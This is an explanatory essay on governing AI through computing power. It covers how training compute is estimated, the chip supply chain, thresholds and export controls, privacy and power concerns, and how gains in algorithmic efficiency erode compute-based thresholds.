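# Computing power as a means of enforcing AI safeguards: thresholds, chip controls and the comparison with nuclear arms control

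## What computing power is and how rules can use it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to carry out very large amounts of arithmetic. AI developers need it to build and run their systems, and they get most of it from specialised chips in large data centres. In recent years governments have begun to regulate AI through compute in two main ways. A compute threshold places a legal duty on a developer who uses more than a set amount of compute to train a system. A compute control restricts who may obtain, rent or use advanced chips. Supporters hope that such rules will lead to safeguards, measures meant to stop an AI system from causing serious harm, such as testing it before release or protecting it from theft.

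Governing AI through compute resembles nuclear arms control, which works largely by tracking and restricting the material a bomb requires. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for this approach and compares compute to uranium.

### Training and inference

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training means finding good values for the parameters. The developer runs data through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the data is text split into short pieces called tokens, and the basic task is to predict the next token.

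*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on one of its model families, divides model development into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text at massive scale. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding. Meta filtered some unsafe material out of the pre-training data, but it built safety mitigations into the model itself during post-training, after most of the compute had been used.

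Inference is the use of the finished model. One chatbot answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular product gives a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training.

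A frontier developer, meaning one that trains models at or near the largest scale of the day, needs thousands of chips in one place for weeks or months. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of the finished model can run on perhaps a few dozen chips. Anyone who has the parameters can make copies, and anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as the largest Llama 3 model. A regulator is therefore much more likely to notice a large training run than to find every computer that later runs the model.

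### Counting operations

Computing work is measured in FLOP, with one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations that a chip or group of chips performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Rules on training runs are usually based on total FLOP, while rules on hardware are usually based on its speed.

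Developers and outside analysts estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counted again each time they are reused. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, explains the six. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token.

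The largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which can also be calculated from the hardware. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in the main configuration each performed about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41 percent of its theoretical peak. Together they performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take about 67 days of continuous running.

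This second method matters for regulation because a cloud company can know how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without knowing anything about the model. The method also requires a guess about how hard the chips worked, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. The errors grow when developers publish little. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 rests partly on secondhand reports and falls in its lowest confidence class, meaning the true value may be about 31 times higher or lower. An outsider could not use such an estimate to decide whether a model had crossed a legal threshold. Enforcing it therefore depends on figures from the developer or whoever supplied the chips.

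The formula still works for newer model designs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so analysts count only the active ones as N. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, treats 6ND as the standard approximation. Model size is a poor guide to training compute. By the paper's figures, Llama 3.1-405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but took only about 22 times as much compute to train, because Qwen3-8B was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

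The formula covers a single pass of training over a known body of text, but developers also use compute for other work, including post-training and experiments. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, at around 1 percent of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Experiments add far more. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A rule based only on the training compute of finished models leaves out the compute used for that work.

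The largest training run of known size in Epoch AI's records was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly thirteen times as much as Llama 3.1-405B. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a 2024 iPad Pro with enough memory would need around 400,000 years to do the same computation. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020.

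### From chip design to user

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. The H100, one such chip, sold for about $34,000 when it was released in 2022. No single chip can train a frontier model, so developers link thousands of chips with fast networking into a cluster that works as one machine. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 24,000 chips in one data-centre building, in servers of eight chips each.

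Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes the many companies involved in supplying AI chips to developers. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and AMD design the chips but mostly do not build them. They send the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC depends on fast memory from three suppliers and on lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced of these machines. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the physical steps. The factory builds up circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. Another plant usually cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and packages the good ones. Manufacturers then mount the packaged chips in servers, which go into data centres.

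Rules can apply at almost any point on this route. Some of the rules below are or have been in force, and others are only proposals.

| Stage | Main parties | What a rule can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing equipment | ASML and other toolmakers | Restrict exports of the machines |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Require identifiers or usage limits in the chip (proposal) |
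| Fabrication and memory | TSMC; SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Bar production or supply for named customers |
| Sale | Chip sellers and resellers | Require an export licence; register each transfer (proposal) |
| Data centre | Cloud companies, large developers | Require owners to report large clusters |
| Cloud rental | Cloud companies and their customers | Require identity checks; limit or refuse service |
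| Training run | Developers | Impose duties above a compute threshold |
| Large-scale deployment | Developers, cloud companies | Make compute conditional on an audit (proposal) |

Only a handful of firms are involved in the early stages of the chip supply chain. Sastry and colleagues argue that this concentration makes compute governable, as does the fact that compute is easy to detect, to measure and to deny people access to. But a regulator who acts early knows little about how a chip will be used. The same H100 can serve a hospital's research project or a weapons programme, so the official who licenses its sale has to judge the buyer. The purpose is clearer once a training run begins, but the developer already has the chips.

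Cloud rental is a further complication, because the company that buys a chip is often not the one that uses it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how much compute a customer uses. To find out what the customer is computing, it would have to monitor them more closely, which would put privacy and trade secrets at risk. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

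### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues name three ways that governments can use compute. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. A government can, for instance, require developers to report large training runs or cloud companies to check who their large customers are. The second is allocation, which means changing who has compute and for which projects. Examples include export bans and public programmes that give academics time on a supercomputer.

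Enforcement means preventing breaches of the rules or responding to them. Governments can fine or prosecute offenders, and cloud companies can cut off customers who break the rules. More speculative ideas would build enforcement into the hardware. A chip could need a licence that a regulator renews remotely, or a large training run could require digital signatures from several parties before it starts. The report describes these mechanisms as unproven and warns that a remote off-switch would be a target for attackers.

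The three uses overlap. A government that withholds chips from a company as a penalty is using allocation to enforce a rule, and it can do so only if it has enough visibility to discover the breach. The scheme comes from a report with nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the report, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge these ties and call suspicion of bias towards developers "healthy". The nineteen authors disagreed about which of the mechanisms would be desirable.

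Compute thresholds mainly give regulators visibility into AI development. A developer that crosses a threshold must, for example, notify a regulator or test its model, but it keeps its chips and can usually continue. Heim and Koessler recommend using thresholds as an "initial filter". They regard compute as a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the risk it poses, so they would use test results to decide which further measures a developer must take. Chip controls work through allocation, by restricting who can get computing power. The United States has used them since October 2022, when it prohibited the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations.

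A rule that measures hardware is still a threshold, not a control, if it denies nobody access. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, set such a threshold by requiring companies to report computing clusters above a certain speed. A law can attach safeguards directly to a threshold by making testing or security one of the duties it triggers. A control may keep an actor from training a large model at all, but it does not make that actor more careful with the compute it still has. Only a conditional control, under which a customer gets chips or cloud time in return for accepting safeguards, would both restrict access and require more care.

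### Who the rules have to reach

Some developers are willing to comply. They will count their FLOP honestly and run the tests the law requires, but those tests and duties may not be enough to make a model safe.

Other developers may want safeguards but fear that adopting them would put them behind their competitors. Testing takes time, and Sastry and colleagues note that rivals would not necessarily match a pause by one company, or by companies in one part of the world. A binding rule could help, since it can place the same burden on every competitor within reach of the law. But a company that complies readily one year may look for ways around the rule the next if a rival pulls ahead.

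A government can refuse to sell chips to rival states, but it cannot fine their laboratories or order them to test a model. Those states can also build their own data centres and, given time, their own chips.

Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to train a frontier model, but they can steal one or download an open-weight model, then run it on far fewer chips than its training required. Sastry and colleagues cite this danger in arguing for regulating development as well as use, because individual copies are very hard to trace and a model that helped to design a pathogen could do great damage even on a small installation. On this view, the best chance to stop such misuse is before anyone can copy the model, so the burden falls on the developer.

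The central question is whether a rule on compute can make all of these actors adopt safeguards. Such a rule can affect criminals only indirectly, through developers who secure their models or decide not to release them. It can change a rival state's training costs, but the state still decides whether to test what it builds.

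## Why computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most promising target, for two reasons. Frontier models need a great deal of it, and it has four properties that make it practical to monitor and restrict: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and only a few companies control key steps in its supply chain. The first reason depends on how closely compute tracks what a model can do. They admit that their focus on deep learning, which requires a lot of compute and underlies most current AI, biases them towards finding compute important, though their case for the four properties does not depend on that focus.

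### The four properties

Large AI clusters are detectable because they take up a lot of space and use a lot of electricity. In 2023 Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and an allocation of power from the grid. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

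Compute is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent time on it, and whoever holds the chip can refuse access or disconnect it. A chip also has a finite capacity, so two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. By contrast, anyone who downloads published data or algorithms can easily make further copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A ban on sharing such knowledge might also hold back law-abiding researchers while doing little to stop foreign or criminal ones.

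Officials can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their specifications, such as operations per second, memory and how fast they exchange data with other chips, so rules can set numerical limits. Skill is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, vary between fields and favour older researchers.

Supply chain concentration strengthens the other three properties, because a government can track and restrict chips by dealing with a small number of firms. New suppliers also take a long time to appear, so a buyer refused by the main suppliers cannot quickly find a replacement of the same quality. For example, the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

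### How the other inputs compare

Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs, and against the trained model that comes out at the end.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
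| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data scores low on detectability because it is intangible and a copy can sit on almost any storage device. Its owner can keep it private but loses control of it once it is published, which fits the medium rating for excludability. Quantifiability is also rated medium, probably because tokens are easy to count but their quality is harder to judge. Developers take much of their data from the public internet, so no small group of suppliers controls it.

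Algorithms are even harder to keep from people, because ideas can spread through research papers and conversations. Researchers can measure how much compute a better algorithm saves, which presumably explains the medium rating for quantifiability. The medium rating for concentration may reflect the role of the leading laboratories, which have become more secretive about their methods.

Talent falls in the middle on most properties. Researchers publish papers and have known employers, which probably makes them easier to find than a file. Governments can influence where they work through visas and research funding, but privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far officials can go. Researchers can also restrain their employers. Google, for example, gave up its part in Project Maven, a US defence contract, after its employees protested.

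Trained models have the most uneven ratings. Only tens of organisations develop frontier models, so development is highly concentrated. But each copy of a model is a set of files that is easy to move and hard to find. A developer can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access to the model, but cannot recall them after a release or a theft. The low rating for quantifiability presumably reflects how hard it is to measure what a model can do.

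### Regulating development as well as deployment

Most product regulation concerns sale and use. Authorities ban goods that fail a standard, or courts hold the manufacturer liable for harm. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for the deployment of AI but think they would be inadequate against the most severe risks.

Copies of a model cost little to run and are hard to trace, and some may be in the hands of thieves, whom legal penalties deter less. The scale of a deployment may also be a poor guide to the harm it can do. A regulator that concentrated on models with millions of users, or on those connected to critical infrastructure, could miss a single user who obtains the design for a computer virus from a model and spreads it anywhere. A model that its developer uses only internally could be riskier still, because it might have access to private code and to its own parameters.

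They therefore want regulators to watch development too, and they consider compute the easiest input to track. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly covers some of the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

This argument applies best to harms that one copy of a model can cause. Some other harms grow with the scale of use, and serving millions of people takes thousands of chips. A regulator could also look for those large deployments by monitoring compute, but it would miss small ones.

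### How well the properties hold up

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database gives a rough test of how easily data centres can be detected. The group finds sites through satellite images and other public evidence, sometimes by chance. Its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio. As of December 3, 2026, they estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the recorded sites are in the United States. The remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden, since the group has not searched everywhere equally. A government with its own satellites and the power to demand records should do better, at least on its own territory.

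An owner could in principle hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues expect this to be expensive and knew of no underground AI supercomputer when they wrote in 2024. A more common difficulty is that most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware. Even when an inspector knows that a building is full of AI chips, a photograph cannot show whether they are training a new model or recommending videos. To find out, the inspector needs information from the owner, given voluntarily or under legal compulsion.

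Chip counts are also imprecise. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from financial reports, analysts and the press. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. A law requiring sellers to report exact numbers could remove much of this uncertainty.

A rule on computing power would still have to specify what to count. Epoch AI converts different chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their peak operations per second, which it describes as an imperfect proxy for real performance. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold. The agent measure reflects memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. A rule based only on operations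 per second would not have captured much of the growth in agent capacity.

The number of chips a company owns does not show how it uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Those chips serve its laboratory Google DeepMind, its products such as search and advertising, and outside customers who rent them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page calls the ranking of such uses among the largest cloud companies "quite unclear". A regulator could use a register of chip owners to find out whom to ask about a training run, but not to detect the run itself.

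Excludability also has limits, because chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. That was about 3 percent of the world's stock, but comparable to the holdings of xAI, a leading American developer. Controls can deny a country most of the world's chips and still let through enough for a frontier developer, if someone can assemble them into working clusters.

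### A concentrated and fast-growing supply

The fourth property holds up well, although concentration varies along the supply chain. In chip design, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at more than 90 percent. In early 2026, Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of total AI computing power at just over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The second figure is lower partly because it includes the specialised chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. It gives a better idea of how many designers a regulator would have to deal with.

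Fabrication is more concentrated than design, because competing designers use the same manufacturer. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for making other firms' chips with the more advanced processes, and Samsung had the rest. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, finds that one Taiwanese foundry still makes most of the chips in American AI data centres. Some analysts think manufacturers could get around ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines by making high-end chips without them, but much less efficiently.

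Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All of them except Meta are major cloud providers, so rules for a few companies could cover much of the market for rented compute.

Most of this hardware is also in the United States. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Some governments can therefore govern compute much more easily than others. The United States has authority over most of the data centres and many of the chip designers, while the Netherlands and Taiwan each have authority over a company that the other companies depend on. A country with few chips and no important supplier can regulate what companies sell to its citizens, but it has little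 control over how those companies develop their models.

The total supply of AI computing power is growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at about sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand. It estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents.

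Rapid growth in computing power can help a regulator. If the world's total grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 62 percent of it is new at the end of that year (1 − 1/2.6 ≈ 0.62). At that rate, a requirement that applied only to new chips, such as an identifier for each one, would cover most of the world's capacity within about a year. The same growth causes problems for any fixed limit on cluster size, because more and more ordinary businesses will exceed it.

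### Privacy, harmless uses and the concentration of power

People use computers in almost every part of their lives, so monitoring computer use can reveal a great deal about them. Companies also have reason to object, because cloud customers want assurance that nobody will copy their work and developers treat the size of their training runs as a trade secret. A government database of such information would attract spies, and a leak could show a rival how much it would cost to match a model.

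Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the checking and why anyone should trust them. They suggest that monitoring software on chips should collect only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and not the training data. Their other example of what it could collect, a snapshot of the model's parameters, is harder to defend on security grounds because anyone who stole a complete snapshot would have the model.

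Rules on compute can also burden people who pose no danger. An export ban that targets the buyer rather than the use stops medical research along with weapons work. Identity checks for large cloud customers might affect few companies at first but a sizable part of the AI industry later, as typical usage grows. Critics of licensing say it could also protect established developers from new competitors, especially if those developers can influence the regulator.

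Governments could also abuse control over compute. An authority that decides who may use large amounts of it could favour its allies or suppress dissent, and a remote off-switch could be misused in the same way. Requiring several parties to approve each large training run would prevent any one of them from acting alone, but it would also let each of them block useful research. Control by one country also creates resentment abroad. France's AI Commission complained that President Biden's executive order on AI helped in "reinforcing American dominance" by slowing foreign development.

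Sastry and colleagues take these dangers seriously and propose guardrails:

- Exempt small-scale AI computing and computing that has nothing to do with AI.
- Develop and use methods of monitoring that protect privacy.
- Use compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.
- Review periodically which technologies the controls cover.
- Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

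The exemption for small users is the most convincing of these. Frontier training happens on an industrial scale, so a regulator can leave home computers and most firms alone. The exemption does less for a hospital or university that rents a large cluster, which would have to rely on privacy-preserving methods that still need research. Periodic review could keep a fixed limit from eventually covering ordinary businesses, if officials keep up with a supply of computing power that more than doubles every year.

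The guardrails are weakest against the concentration of power. Procedural safeguards such as appeals and independent oversight can restrain a government that respects its own courts but offer little protection from one that does not. A remote off-switch is also more dangerous than a duty to report large clusters, because it gives officials control over an important part of the economy rather than just information. The authors say that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

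### Legal authority

A government also needs the legal power to impose such rules. Bernabei and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a 2016 dispute in which the FBI insisted that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the demand in court. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the case, so the dispute never settled how far the US government can compel a technology company to help. Bernabei and colleagues expect a similar fight if officials demand access to monitoring mechanisms on chips.

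A clear statute would give a regulator stronger legal authority than an executive order such as Biden's. Cooperation from companies might make a dispute less likely. Bernabei and colleagues note that the largest American laboratories made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international agency to verify the use of compute. But these promises can't replace legal authority, because a company that agrees to share information voluntarily can later change its mind.

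National law also applies only within a country's borders. States with young AI industries, such as France and the United Arab Emirates, may be reluctant to join a US-led system that limits their growth, and China would be even harder to persuade. Bernabei and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is political rather than technical. That may be too optimistic about the technology, since the on-chip verification they envisage was still a proposal when they wrote.

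### Whether governing compute is enough

The evidence supports the claim that compute is the easiest AI input to govern. Outsiders may overlook data centres, and some chips reach buyers who should not have them, but tracking every copy of an algorithm or dataset would be far harder. This comparison does not establish whether a government that controls compute can prevent serious harm.

Sastry and colleagues say that other measures are probably necessary for dangerous systems that need little compute, such as specialised military AI. Exempting small users makes this gap unavoidable, because the exemption that protects hobbyists' privacy also covers small but dangerous projects. Sastry and colleagues also expect regulators to use other tools, including standards for how models perform in tests and requirements for training data, methods and staff.

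Those tools matter even for the largest developers. A regulator that controls compute can require a safety audit before granting access, but a poor audit would still let a dangerous model through. The quality of the audit depends on how well anyone can test a model for danger.

The advantages of compute could also shrink. If developers learn to split a training run efficiently across many small data centres, large runs will be harder to notice. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so many more developers may later be able to build a model that only a few companies can build today. Regulators could still find whoever trains the largest models, but other developers could also build dangerous ones.

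## How far training compute determines what a model can do

A compute threshold identifies dangerous models only if the models with the most training compute are the most capable, and the most capable are the most dangerous. Researchers have good evidence that, among frontier models of the same period, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The link between capability and danger is much weaker. The link between compute and capability also weakens over time, as developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute.

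### The evidence from scaling

Researchers study the effect of compute by training a series of increasingly large models and recording each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. Heim and Koessler note that models with lower loss tend to be more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by outside experts, gives the usual explanation, which is that extra compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data.

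*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute, release period and developer of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. With period and developer held constant, ten times more compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79. That would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent, and a score of 90 percent to about 95 percent.

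Across all 809 models, differences in compute accounted for only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Developers' techniques and the peculiarities of individual models accounted for most of the rest. Even within one company, some models turned compute into performance about 40 times more efficiently than others. But compute was the main factor at the frontier. The regression attributed to compute 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88 percent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best late one.

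These shares come from a statistical comparison of existing models, not an experiment. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5, so the comparison depends partly on outside estimates. Still, the result fits how developers behave, since they would have little reason to spend so much on ever larger training runs if clever techniques could replace the extra compute.

### From capability to danger

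Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be riskier. Many skills, such as automated hacking, have harmful as well as useful applications. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage.

But two equally capable models can carry very different risks. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by Cohere, which develops language models, lists training data, safety work and where people deploy the model among the reasons. A small specialised model can also be more dangerous in its own field than a large general one. President Biden's executive order allowed for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequence data.

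The scaling evidence provides little direct information about danger. MMLU-Pro measures how well a model answers academic questions, and a high score does not show that the model could help someone make a weapon, or that it would agree to. A regulator who uses compute to judge danger therefore has to infer a benchmark score from compute, and then danger from the score.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

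The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time. This fall is usually called algorithmic progress, which is slightly misleading because better training data also contributes to it.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. A later recalculation put the 95 percent confidence interval at 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed results from many benchmarks on one scale to compare models with no benchmark in common. Its main estimate was a sixfold fall a year.

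A simpler method is to choose a capability level, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through the points. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median estimate across capability levels was that the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, while a weighted average reflecting the author's judgement was about 60-fold. MIRI is a research institute that has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

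Trend lines fitted to a handful of models are very unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that one-month gain over a year would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, annually.

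The 2024 study's statistical model treated all developers as equally skilled at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. Ho, first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, accepts that the objection is serious. His best guess, including post-training, is still about tenfold growth a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

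Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that three estimates of progress, each roughly three- to fourfold a year, describe different things. Two concern training efficiency, while the third concerns the falling cost of running models, which the post attributes mostly to distillation (training small models on the outputs of larger ones).

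### How quickly a capability becomes cheap

If the rate of progress is constant, a short formula gives the compute that a fixed capability will need in the future:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

C0 is the training compute needed today, g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year, and t is the number of years. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year. It will need 10^25 FLOP when 3^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. The result is very sensitive to g:

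| Fall per year (g) | Basis of the estimate | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years, starting at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 5.1 years | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 2.1 | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 3.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | Statistical model, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | Common scale across benchmarks | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
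| 10 | Ho's best guess, with post-training | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 60 | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold meant to catch a dangerous capability. It says developers could also eventually train a model with that capability on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, or even on a single consumer chip.

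An H100 working at the rate Meta achieved for Llama 3 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today could be trained on a single H100 in a year after about eight years of progress, or after about four years if the annual fall is tenfold. This rough estimate ignores the limited memory of a single chip. It also assumes that progress is as fast in small training runs as in large ones, which experiments suggest it has not been.

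The rate of efficiency progress could also change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what happens if AI systems take over more of the research that improves AI. In 49 percent of the simulations, this led to self-sustaining acceleration without any extra chips. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affected that result more than all the other inputs combined, and Tadepalli notes that published estimates of the rate differ by roughly a factor of ten.

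### Better algorithms and better data

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They varied the components of a small language model one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes, including the move away from an older type of network called the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

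The researchers then compared LSTMs with transformers, the design behind current language models, at different scales. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. They extended the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical large training run in 2023, and estimated that the early transformer was 352 times more efficient than the LSTM at that scale. A better balance between model size and training data improved efficiency by a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold.

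The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures rely on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also left out improvements in training data. To measure the effect of these improvements, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year.

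Patel and Han warn that data quality might matter less for large models, which have more room for low-quality text. They also think that expressing the value of the new methods as a compute multiplier understates it, because their main benefit was to make very large training runs possible. Many earlier designs would have become unstable or run out of memory at that size.

Ho suspects that data accounts for much of the gain in leading models too. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. That seems too much for the changes in design to explain. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic (model-generated) text. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars on data.

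### Training after the main run

Post-training can improve a model a great deal with little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. One important use of post-training is to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first in late 2024. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models performed as well as conventional models with about ten times their training compute.

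A newer model can be trained with less compute than the one it replaces. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who used training compute to rank the two models by capability would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

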